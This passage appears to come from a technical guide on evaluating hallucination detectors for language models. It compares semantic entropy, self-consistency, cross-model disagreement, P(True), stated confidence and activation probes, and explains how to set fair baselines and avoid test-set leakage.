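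Gabriel and Wang compared several of these measures on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, whose factual questions are often about obscure subjects. They used three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The AUROCs below are averages over the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Score | Answers the model generates | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | 1 | 0.820 |
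| Agreement with the greedy answer, by meaning | 11 | 0.793 |
| Agreement on the full text | 11 | 0.791 |
| Agreement on the first three words | 11 | 0.782 |
| Agreement on the first word | 11 | 0.752 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 1 | 0.700 |

First-token entropy, which takes the least compute, did best on average, although its lead over agreement by meaning could be due to chance in three of the six combinations. Grouping answers by meaning raised the AUROC by only 0.002 over plain text matching, probably because short answers leave little room for different wordings. Adding agreement by meaning to first-token entropy raised the AUROC by 0.021 on average, so the ten extra samples provided a little information that the first token lacked.

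### Semantic entropy in practice

Grouping answers by meaning matters more when the answers are sentences. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested 30 combinations of model and task with sentence-length answers. Semantic entropy, which uses this grouping, had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy computed from token-sequence probabilities without it.

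The program forms the groups by going through the sampled answers in turn. It adds an answer to an existing group if the answer and a member of that group entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group. To check entailment, it uses either a general language model or a smaller one trained for that task.

The entailment model can be too strict. "Ottawa, Ontario" entails "Ottawa", but "Ottawa" doesn't mention a province, so a strict model could put "Ottawa, Ontario" in its own group. The groups would then have five, three, one and one answers, and the semantic entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.17. In a real example from Farquhar and colleagues, a Llama model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups, which resulted in a high uncertainty score for a correct answer.

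The calculation above uses the discrete version of semantic entropy, which requires only text. Another version multiplies token probabilities to get the probability of each answer, adds these up within each group, and averages −log of the group probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well. The discrete version also avoids the bias caused by longer answers having lower probabilities.

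The discrete version divides each group's size by the number of samples. The formula in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) divides by the number of groups instead, which must be a mistake, since it would give shares of 2, 1 and ⅓ in the example. Some papers, including *HalluScan* (2026), also divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that the largest possible value is 1. This turns 0.90 into 0.39 but does not affect the AUROC if every question has the same number of samples.

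Two papers can use the name for different quantities. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores each claim by classifying 25 samples as supporting it, contradicting it or doing neither, then taking the entropy over those three classes. For the claim that the capital is Ottawa, "Toronto" and "Montreal" would both count as contradictions, so the ten samples above would split six to four and the entropy would be 0.67. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings. Like an embedding grader, this version could treat "1998" and "1999" as the same answer.

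Long answers need more work because two biographies of the same person may match on some facts and differ on others. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question. For each question, they computed the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, and they averaged these values over a claim's questions to get its uncertainty. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true, but the number of model calls grows with the number of claims and the number of questions per claim.

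Kossen and colleagues put the usual cost of semantic entropy at five to ten times that of a single answer. Their alternative is a probe that predicts semantic entropy from the model's activations. To train it, they:

1. Generate a greedy answer to each training question and save the activations at one layer and one token position.
2. Sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute the semantic entropy.
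3. Label each question "high" or "low", choosing the cut-off that minimises the squared distances between the entropies and the mean of their own class.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activations.

After training, the probe needs no extra samples and, like the probe of Phillips and colleagues, can work before the model has answered. It is trained to predict the model's own inconsistency, so its training questions need no reference answers, whereas the probe of Phillips and colleagues requires graded answers. In Kossen and colleagues' tests, probes trained on inconsistency transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, but they did not perform as well as the sampling methods. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) instead tries to reduce the computation needed to estimate semantic entropy, using a Bayesian method.

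### Why these measures miss confidently wrong answers

Suppose a model has learned from faulty training data that the capital of Canada is Toronto, and gives that answer 97% of the time. The chance that ten samples are all "Toronto" is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. When they all match, self-consistency is perfect and semantic entropy is zero, so both measures give the wrong answer the lowest possible uncertainty.

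Taking more samples doesn't help when the model gives the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A thousand samples would show that it gives another answer 3% of the time, but on other questions it gives the right answer 97% of the time. Sampling measures how the model spreads its probability over possible answers, and that spread is the same in both cases. *Reliability Scales Inversely* makes this point formally by describing semantic entropy as a function of the model's output distribution alone.

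Single-run measures have this problem too. If a model gives "Toronto" a probability of 0.97, the answer will have a high log-probability and a low token entropy. A semantic entropy probe also has the problem, because its training labels mark such questions as "low".

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons such as the random seed. In one of their examples, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets sometimes names the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception. These errors still count against semantic entropy in their tests, which label every wrong answer as wrong. The AUROC of 0.790 suggests that inconsistent errors were common for those models and questions.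 If most of a model's errors are consistent, semantic entropy will do much worse.

### Comparing different models

A second model may not share the first one's mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this idea to catch confidently wrong answers. Let *s* be the similarity of two answers, from 0 to 1. They compute three quantities:

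- self-disagreement = 1 − average *s* between the model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average *s* between the model's answers and those of a set of models
- extra disagreement = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

They call self-disagreement "aleatoric" and extra disagreement "epistemic" uncertainty. They compute *s* from sentence embeddings, but the calculation is easier to follow if *s* is 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise. In the question about Canada, 6² + 3² + 1² = 46 of the 100 ordered pairs of samples agree, counting each sample's match with itself, so self-disagreement is 0.54. If the model instead says "Toronto" ten times, its self-disagreement is 0. If 8 of 10 answers from other models are then "Ottawa" and 2 are "Toronto", total uncertainty is 0.8, all of it extra disagreement. If the other models say "Toronto" every time, total uncertainty is 0 even though the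 answer is wrong.

Hamidieh and colleagues present total uncertainty as the sum of self-disagreement and extra disagreement. The self-disagreement cancels out in the sum, so total uncertainty is just how much the model's answers differ from those of the set.

They tested the method with five models of seven to nine billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation. They used ten answers for each measure: two from each of the five models for total uncertainty, and ten from one model for self-disagreement. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, wrong answers had significantly more extra disagreement than right ones, which is direct evidence that comparing models can catch some confidently wrong answers.

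Across all models and tasks, the AUROC rose from 0.707 with self-disagreement to 0.746 with total uncertainty. The largest average gain, 0.15, was on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. But the AUROC sometimes fell. For Llama-3.1-8B, it dropped from 0.808 to 0.713 on NQ-Open and from 0.727 to 0.626 on a set of mathematics problems.

Some of the gains depend on very few errors. The researchers used 100 questions from each dataset, and Mistral-7B answered 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, so its rise from 0.458 to 0.819 on that dataset depends on about five wrong answers. They also compared total uncertainty with 15 other scores for Mistral on eight datasets. Total uncertainty had the highest average, 0.718 against 0.639 for the runner-up, but at least one other score beat it on four of the datasets.

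The method works best when a question has one right answer that all the models would phrase similarly. On summaries, two models can give different answers that are both right. The method is also weaker if the models learned the same misconception, which seems likely for models trained on similar data. The other models also add information of their own. In a test on TriviaQA, the gains were greater when the second model was larger and more capable. A team with access to a better model could use that model's answers instead, so a fair comparison should report how accurate the other models are.

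### Asking the model

The model can also judge its own answer. The usual method, which Phalod traces to 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues, shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the next token. If *a* is the total probability of the tokens that mean "True", including variants in capitals or with a leading space, and *b* is the total for "False", then

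P(True) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, P(True) is 0.75, and the score for doubt is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. This takes one extra call, which is short because the model doesn't have to write anything. Kossen and colleagues use a longer version whose prompt includes several sampled answers and some graded examples. That version requires labels and about as many samples as semantic entropy does. Papers call both versions P(True), but the AUROC of 0.698 that Farquhar and colleagues report is for the longer one and is little evidence of how well the short one performs.

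Phalod used the short version, and his results vary widely. The self-check evaluated the option with the highest averaged log-probability. The table lists the self-check's AUROC next to those of the two maximum-probability scores.

| Model and dataset | Averaged log-probability | Summed log-probability | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
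| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the self-check is excellent on science questions and mediocre on misconceptions. A model that has learned a falsehood may also endorse it when asked, which could explain the gap, although the two datasets differ in other ways. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 is well below chance, so it tended to be more confident about its wrong answers than its right ones. Rewording the prompt to describe the task as an audit raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

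DeepSeek's poor results may reflect the test more than the model. Phalod scored fixed options and never let the models reason in writing, as DeepSeek was trained to do. It chose the right option for only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions, close to guessing among four options. Phalod's results still show that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. On TruthfulQA, the self-check with Qwen2.5-7B does better than the averaged log-probability but worse than the summed one, which needs no extra call to the model.

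If the interface returns only text, the model can state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and the uncertainty score is 1 minus that number. Requesting the number along with the answer takes little extra computation but may change the answer. Requesting it in a separate call avoids this.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o mini on PopQA. Stated confidence had a correlation of about 0.54 with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and this hardly changed when the prompt was reworded or the 0 to 1 scale was replaced with 0 to 20 or 0 to 100. Both measures were badly overconfident. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was about 0.34 for stated confidence. The model was wrong on about 62% of the questions, so stating a confidence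 of 0.38 every time would have given a better score of 0.24. Stated confidence was therefore less accurate as a probability than a fixed number, but unlike a fixed number it can still be useful for ranking answers.

How well it ranks them depends on the model. In Gabriel and Wang's tests on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.614 for Llama and 0.774 for Qwen. On Qwen, it narrowly beat first-token entropy.

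### Models that return only text

Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so a team can use only stated confidence and sampling. Zong and colleagues could not get token probabilities for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so they ranked the answers to PopQA by stated confidence. When GPT-5 mini answered only the 56% of questions where its stated confidence was highest, 32% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 54% over all questions. When Gemini answered only its most confident 71%, its error rate fell from about 44% to 33%. The paper's appendix gives the identifier of "GPT-5 mini" as gpt-5.5, so it isn't certain which model produced those results.

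Zong and colleagues' own method lets the model decide when to answer. The prompt sets a score of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also includes a request for a confidence and some principles about honesty. A model that maximised its expected points would answer only if its chance of being right was above 70%. Compared with simple ranking by stated confidence at the same coverage, the method lowered the error rate of the given answers from 33.0% to 32.2% for Gemini and from 57% to 52% for Llama-3-8B, but raised it from 32% to 36% for GPT-5 mini. Without the request for a confidence, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%.

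Comparing answers from different models also works with text alone. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 with self-disagreement to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's first score was close to chance, and its improved score is still weak. Both models are much less capable than current ones, whose errors may be more or less consistent.

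When a closed model doesn't expose token probabilities, a team can pass its answer through an open model and use the open model's token probabilities instead. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* points out that this measures the open model's uncertainty about the text, which can be misleading if the two models differ in knowledge or style. The result may still be a useful detector, but the team should not report it as the closed model's token entropy. Sampling from a closed model can also be harder to control. GPT-5 mini, for example, has no temperature setting, so a team can't reproduce the temperature used in an earlier paper.

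### Which baselines to report

The table assumes ten samples per question and lists the costs beyond generating the answer itself.

| Baseline | Access | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Text | None |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens or one short call |
| Self-consistency | Text | Ten answers, plus grouping if by meaning |
| Semantic entropy, discrete | Text | Ten answers and grouping |
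| Disagreement between models | Text from several models | About ten answers across the models |
| Summed and averaged log-probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Maximum probability and margin | Probabilities of the options | None if the model already scores every option |
| Mean token entropy and first-token entropy | Probabilities of many possible tokens | None |
| P(True), short version | Probabilities of "True" and "False" | One short call |
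| P(True), long version | The same, plus graded examples | About ten answers and one long call |
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations | Almost none after training, which takes ten answers per training question |

A reasonable minimum depends on the access:

- **Text only:** answer length, stated confidence, self-consistency and semantic entropy. The last two can share one set of samples.
- **Token probabilities:** all of these, plus summed and averaged log-probability, mean token entropy, first-token entropy and the short version of P(True). For multiple-choice questions, add the maximum probability and the margin.
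- **Activations:** all of the above, plus a semantic entropy probe.

If the team claims that its detector catches confidently wrong answers, the baselines should include disagreement between models, because most of the others can't catch these answers.

The team runs an open-weight model, so the longest list of baselines applies. Sampling will take 10,000 extra answers for the 1,000 test questions, but the log-probabilities and first-token entropy require only the token probabilities from answers the team already has. The team should compute those first, because if any of them scored above 0.78, the probe would no longer lead.

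## Giving the baselines an equal chance

The team trained its probe on graded answers and tried several layers before settling on one. For the baseline, token entropy, the team used a fixed formula with no labels or tuning. Some of the probe's three-point lead could therefore come from the labels and tuning rather than the activations. Other comparisons favor the baseline, for example when self-consistency uses ten extra answers per question and the probe uses only one.

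### The same labels and the same tuning

The team can train the baseline on the same graded answers as the probe by fitting a small logistic regression to several output-probability scores for each answer. Good candidates are the summed and averaged log-probability; the mean, largest and first-token entropy; and the number of tokens. The regression needs more than one score because a regression on token entropy alone would rank the answers in the same order as entropy does, so its AUROC would still be 0.75.

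Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, ran a comparison that separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the activations. They trained one random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) on probability and entropy features, and another that also had the model's activations. These are their AUROCs on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects:

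| Model | Best untrained score | Trained on probability features | Trained with activations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.833 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.830 |

For Gemma, the score rises by 0.091 from the first column to the last, but 0.034 of that comes from training on features that any probability baseline could use. For the two Llama models, training the baseline made almost no difference. Averaged over all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the score is 0.751 for the untrained baseline, 0.769 for the trained baseline and 0.813 with activations. Equal supervision therefore reduced the activations' lead from 0.062 to 0.044. The MMLU results are the most trustworthy, because Liu and colleagues graded answers in the other datasets by word overlap. The largest gain from activations (0.14) was on one of those other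 datasets.

The type of classifier also matters. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same linear classifier on 19 different sets of features. Hidden states and attention patterns did best when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and adding probability scores to hidden states reliably helped. When they replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, strong features such as hidden states gained little, but single scores and other small feature sets often improved. A linear classifier can therefore suit the probe but understate how well the baseline could do, so the team should try a nonlinear one on its few baseline scores. Labels need not be an obstacle, because the probes in the same study reached most of their performance with 128 to 256 graded examples.

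Tuning a probe means choosing a layer, a token position and a penalty on large weights. The baselines have settings too, such as which tokens to average over, the sampling temperature and the wording of the prompt. The team should choose all of these on the same validation data and try about the same number of combinations for each method.

The prompt alone can substantially change how well a baseline performs. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) used the average of the highest probabilities for the first answer token as a confidence score. On Mintaka, a set of factual questions, asking Llama 3 8B to answer in one word raised the score's AUROC from 0.649 to 0.721. On another dataset, ParaRel, the same change lowered it from 0.710 to 0.692, so whether to ask for one-word answers should be tuned rather than fixed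 by default.

### The same cost and the same answer

Several studies give the sampling baseline only a few samples. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), for example, compares a probe on medical questions with self-consistency from three samples. That score has only four possible values, so ties are common. A probe that beats it may still lose to the same method with ten samples. One remedy is to give each method the same number of samples. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) does this for training, using 16 extra samples per question to compute the target scores for both its own probe and a semantic entropy probe.

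Plotting AUROC against compute per question is more informative than comparing the methods at a single matched budget. Once the team has drawn ten samples per question, it can compute self-consistency from the first two, the first five and all ten without running the model again. Token entropy and the probe each need only one answer, so each is a single point on the plot. If self-consistency passes 0.78 only at ten samples, the probe is better for a system that can't draw that many. The labels and compute used to train the probe are worth reporting separately, since they are needed once and not for every question.

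Srey and colleagues trained probes on short benchmark questions and tested them on factual claims from longer texts. The probes read one generated answer, while the sampling methods used five samples. On Qwen, the probes were among the best methods, but on Gemma and Llama, scores that needed no training often did as well or better. Because no method consistently had the highest AUROC, methods that need less compute have the advantage.

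The methods also have to score the same answer. Suppose the team grades the greedy answer for the probe but the most common of the ten samples for self-consistency. If the majority vote is right on 40 questions that the greedy answer gets wrong, and never the reverse, the probe is tested on 300 wrong answers and self-consistency on 260. Self-consistency would have easily detected the 40 missing errors, because those greedy answers disagreed with most of the samples. Without them, its AUROC may fall even though the system's answers have improved.

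To avoid this, the team should generate one greedy answer per question, grade it once and compute every score for that answer. The self-consistency score would then be the share of sampled answers that agree with it, as in the medical study.

### What the question gives away

Even if the probe beats token entropy in a fair comparison, it may have learned only which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, because the model's activations encode the question. For example, it could learn that the model does badly on minor football clubs and flag every answer about them, whether or not the model knows the particular fact. The team therefore also needs a baseline that predicts failure from the question alone.

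A simple text baseline uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in each question and gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset. A logistic regression uses these weighted counts to predict whether the model's answer will be wrong. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares its probes with such a classifier and with always guessing the more common label. It treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe beats both. Its text baseline can also use the topic, the question's length, and whether the question mentions a year.

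Seo and colleagues used a small sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which has little factual knowledge. A classifier using the encoder's output predicted from the question alone whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. They also regrouped some of the datasets so that the training and test questions shared no topics. The probe here is a three-layer network that reads Llama's activations at the start of the answer.

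| Dataset | Topics in the test | Question only | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | seen in training | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel | new | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Explain (longer answers) | seen in training | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain | new | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

The probe's AUROC of 0.888 on ParaRel is only about 0.06 higher than the 0.826 of a classifier with no access to Llama. The probe beats the first-token confidence score with the one-word prompt by almost 0.2 on familiar topics, but falls behind it on new topics, where that score reaches 0.731.

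Seo and colleagues interpret the difference between the two columns as the part of the probe's performance that comes from the model's awareness of its own knowledge. They report that this part grows when they control for topic. It does on ParaRel, but on Explain it falls by more than half. The subtraction is also only a rough guide, because a small encoder may fail to recognise that a person is obscure when a larger model can tell from the question. The difference then overstates how much of the probe's performance comes from self-knowledge.

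A question-only classifier, which learns which questions are hard, is still a legitimate detector if users ask the same kinds of questions as the test set. It can also decline a question before the model runs. If the probe does no better than this classifier, the team has no reason to deploy the probe. Either one may fail when the topics change.

Another approach is to remove the suspect information before training the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* does this for prompt length. It fits a straight line to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation vector from the prompt's length, then subtracts the prediction. A probe trained on what remains can't use any linear relationship with length, though it could still use a nonlinear one.

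The text baseline can also use the answer. Kirin gave a TF-IDF classifier the same 48 tokens of reasoning that his probe used. Once both methods also had the facts about each question's difficulty, adding the hidden states improved on the word counts by only 0.014 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.050). But in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which looks for high-stakes conversations rather than wrong answers, a TF-IDF classifier did much worse than the probe.

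### Recalling a fact and recalling a falsehood

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, and that it recalls false associations in much the same way as true ones. If a model has learned nothing about a person and guesses a birthplace, the guess looks different internally from a recalled fact. But if it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is drawing on a strong association between the two names, and a probe may detect nothing unusual.

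To test this, they turned facts from Wikidata into 12,293 sentences for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete. For each wrong completion, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right completions, they classed the error as associated, meaning that the model had relied on what it had learned about the subject. They classed the rest as unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. They then tested how well several scores could separate each kind from right answers:

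| Score | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Popularity is the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. It does about as well as the answer's probability, which supports the claim that these scores largely measure how familiar the model is with the subject. Popularity also predicts the kind of error. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%. A product whose users ask mainly about famous people and places would therefore see a larger share of hard-to-detect errors.

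A single AUROC can hide this problem. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors, so if one probe matched both of Llama's figures in the table, its overall AUROC would be 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately.

These numbers don't fully support Cheang and colleagues' stronger conclusion, that the states do not encode truthfulness. On Llama's associated errors, the probe's AUROC is 0.20 higher than that of the answer's probability, which is at chance. On the unassociated errors, it is only 0.06 higher than that of popularity. The probe improves most on the baselines for the errors where its own AUROC is lowest, although that AUROC, 0.69, is too low to rely on. Some of the similarity also comes from the classification, which selects errors that depend on the subject more than the average right answer does. Cheang and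 colleagues acknowledge this for their attention results, and they found the same pattern when they corrupted other parts of the computation. All of the evidence comes from short factual completions by two fairly small models.

### Two audits with cheap baselines

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on models small enough to run on a laptop or phone. They asked each model 200 TriviaQA questions and drew five extra samples per question. The low-compute baseline was the word overlap between the model's answer and the samples. SelfCheckGPT measures how many samples contradict the answer, and the token margin is computed from the answer's own log-probabilities.

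| Score | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| Token margin | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 | 0.856 |

Word overlap came first on Llama and third on Qwen, while semantic entropy came last on Llama and first on Qwen. Mittal and Mittal conclude that rankings don't carry over between models and that word overlap is statistically indistinguishable from the more elaborate sampling methods. The second conclusion needs care, because Llama gave only 12 right answers and Qwen only 5. Each of Qwen's right answers determines a fifth of the AUROC. Moving one of them past 35 of the 195 wrong answers would change the AUROC by 0.036, the gap between the best and worst detectors. With so few right answers, the intervals would probably overlap even if one method were much better.

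The low accuracy is suspicious because the grader used exact match, with word overlap as a fallback, and both tend to reject wordy answers. Wordy answers probably also overlap less with one another, so the word-overlap baseline and the grader may share a bias. The paper also describes this baseline as needing no sampling, but it uses the same five samples as the other methods and omits only the model that checks entailment. The study is still a good reason to include word overlap in a comparison on short answers, but it doesn't show that the entailment model is useless.

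The second audit has more data and clearer results. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools. The agents handled simulated airline and retail customers, and a run succeeded only if the database ended in the correct state. Of 660 runs, 596 failed. The paper's detector needs no labelled failures. It measures how far the activations at each step are from the average of known successful runs, and uses the largest distance as the run's score.

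| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of the activations from successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| A language model as judge | 0.433 |

The judge labelled 99% of the runs failures. That would be about 90% accurate because most runs failed, but the judge's probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance. Counting steps predicted failure far better than asking a model to read the transcript. Naagarajan and Streif emphasise the activation detector's lead of 0.147 over transcript length, but step count is the stronger trivial baseline, and the detector leads it by 0.071. Removing the linear effect of log transcript length lowers the detector's AUROC from 0.787 to 0.679, so length explains only part of its performance.

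A baseline's strength can also depend on details of the test. Transcript length had an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks and 0.456 on retail tasks. On a related set of runs, the text score fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when an open model replaced GPT-4o as the simulated customer. A detector tested only with the open model as the customer would have been compared with a much weaker baseline.

Naagarajan and Streif also tested methods that name the step where a run went wrong. On three of their test sets, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. The activation method was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time, and a GPT-4o judge also did worse than the rule on all three. The rule did better because the labels usually mark the end of the run. Most of the failed runs had no single step that made success impossible, so the labelling convention marked the point where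 the agent gave up. A second judge, a Mistral model, was at a disadvantage until the researchers gave it this convention, which raised its accuracy on one airline set from 41% to 85%.

They propose reporting a method's accuracy minus that of the best rule that uses only position. They choose the rule on a random half of the runs and test it on the other half. Across several benchmarks, 6 of 30 comparisons showed a clear gain over such a rule after correction for the number of tests. All six involved judges used to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution.

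### Whether the detector adds anything

Subtracting one AUROC from another can't tell the team whether the probe and the baseline catch the same errors. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that token entropy has only two values, high and low. It is high for 210 of the 300 wrong answers and 140 of the 700 right ones. For a score with two values, the AUROC is

½ + ½ × (share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged)

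so entropy has an AUROC of ½ + ½ × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.75. Now take two new detectors. Detector A flags only answers with low entropy: 60 of the wrong ones and 28 of the right ones. Detector B flags nine-tenths of the answers with high entropy, whether they are wrong or right, and no others.

| Rule | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 210 | 140 | 0.75 |
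| Detector A | 60 | 28 | 0.58 |
| Detector B | 189 | 126 | 0.725 |
| High entropy or detector A | 270 | 168 | 0.83 |
| High entropy or detector B | 210 | 140 | 0.75 |

Adding detector A to entropy raises the AUROC by 0.08, even though A performs poorly on its own, because A finds two-thirds of the confidently wrong answers. Detector B performs nearly as well as entropy on its own, but combining them brings no improvement. Among answers with high entropy, 60% are wrong whether or not B flags them, so no other way of combining B with entropy would help either.

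With real scores, the team can measure added value in three steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression on the baseline scores alone.
2. Fit a second one on the same scores plus the probe's score, using the same examples.
3. Compare the two AUROCs on held-out answers.

The probe's scores in step 2 must come from answers that were not used to train it. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) makes this kind of comparison, testing probe scores combined with the model's maximum probability against the maximum probability alone. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, many combinations of a probe and a baseline did better than either alone, but adding a prompted one-billion-parameter Gemma model to the probe made its results much worse.

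Fitting all the activations and the baseline scores in one regression is riskier. Kirin tried this with 24,576 activation values and a handful of simple features, and in one check the features received 0.011% of the weight. The combined probe scored about the same as one with only the activations, which would have hidden any contribution from the features. He then compressed the activations before adding the features. Reducing the probe to a single score, as in step 2, also avoids the problem.

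If step 1 includes only token entropy, the probe can raise the AUROC just by recognizing hard questions and long answers. The team should therefore also include the other probability scores, the answer's length and the output of a question-only classifier. If adding the probe still raises the AUROC on held-out answers, it is detecting errors that all of these baselines miss.

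## Splitting the data so that the test is held out

An answer is held out only if it had no influence on the detector. The team didn't train the probe on its 1,000 test answers, but it also tried the probe on several layers. If it chose the layer with the highest AUROC on those same answers, part of its 0.78 AUROC is due to luck.

### Choices that can leak test information

Any choice that the team makes after looking at test results can carry information from the test set into the detector.

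| Choice | How the test set can influence it |
|---|---|
| Probe weights | The training data include test answers or near copies of them |
| Layer | The team plots test AUROC by layer and reports the peak |
| Token position | The team compares positions on the test answers |
| Regularisation (the penalty on large weights) | The team tunes it on the test answers |
| Score direction | The team reverses the sign if the AUROC is below 0.5 |
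| Scaling | The team computes means and standard deviations over all the data |
| Prompt wording | The team rewrites the prompt until the test result improves |
| Threshold | The team picks the cut-off with the best test result |
| Which detector to report | The team tests six detectors and writes up the best |

Training on test answers distorts the results most. Activation vectors often have about 4,000 numbers, so a linear probe trained on the 1,000 test answers could separate them perfectly even if the labels were random. Using test answers to compute the scaling usually matters least, because means and standard deviations don't depend on the labels.

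Reversing a score's sign whenever it falls below chance has a small effect, but it always helps the detector. On 1,000 answers, it would raise the average for a useless score from 0.5 to about 0.516. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) instead kept the direction that earlier work had given each untrained score, and one score came out at 0.491.

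A score can also include information that defines the label. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, as a detector of misbehavior such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On one benchmark, an answer counted as a failure only if it was wrong and the model that gave it had assigned it a probability of at least 0.8. A rule that combined Jev's answers with that probability looked like a good detector. But when the researchers shuffled Jev's answers among the examples, the rule still had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, so most of its success came from the definition of the label. They excluded such rules from their results.

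### How much picking the best layer adds

Suppose a model has 30 layers and a probe on any of them has a true AUROC of 0.70. On a test with 400 questions and 120 wrong answers, the measured AUROCs vary around 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.03. To simulate choosing the layer with the highest measured AUROC, one can draw 30 values from a normal distribution with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.03, keep the highest, and repeat this many times. If the layers' sampling errors are independent, the highest value averages 0.761. It exceeds 0.75, the AUROC of the team's entropy baseline, in 77% of the repetitions, although every probe's true AUROC is 0.70.

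Layers of one model are not independent, because each one modifies the output of the one before. If every pair of layers has a correlation *r* between its errors, the expected highest value is

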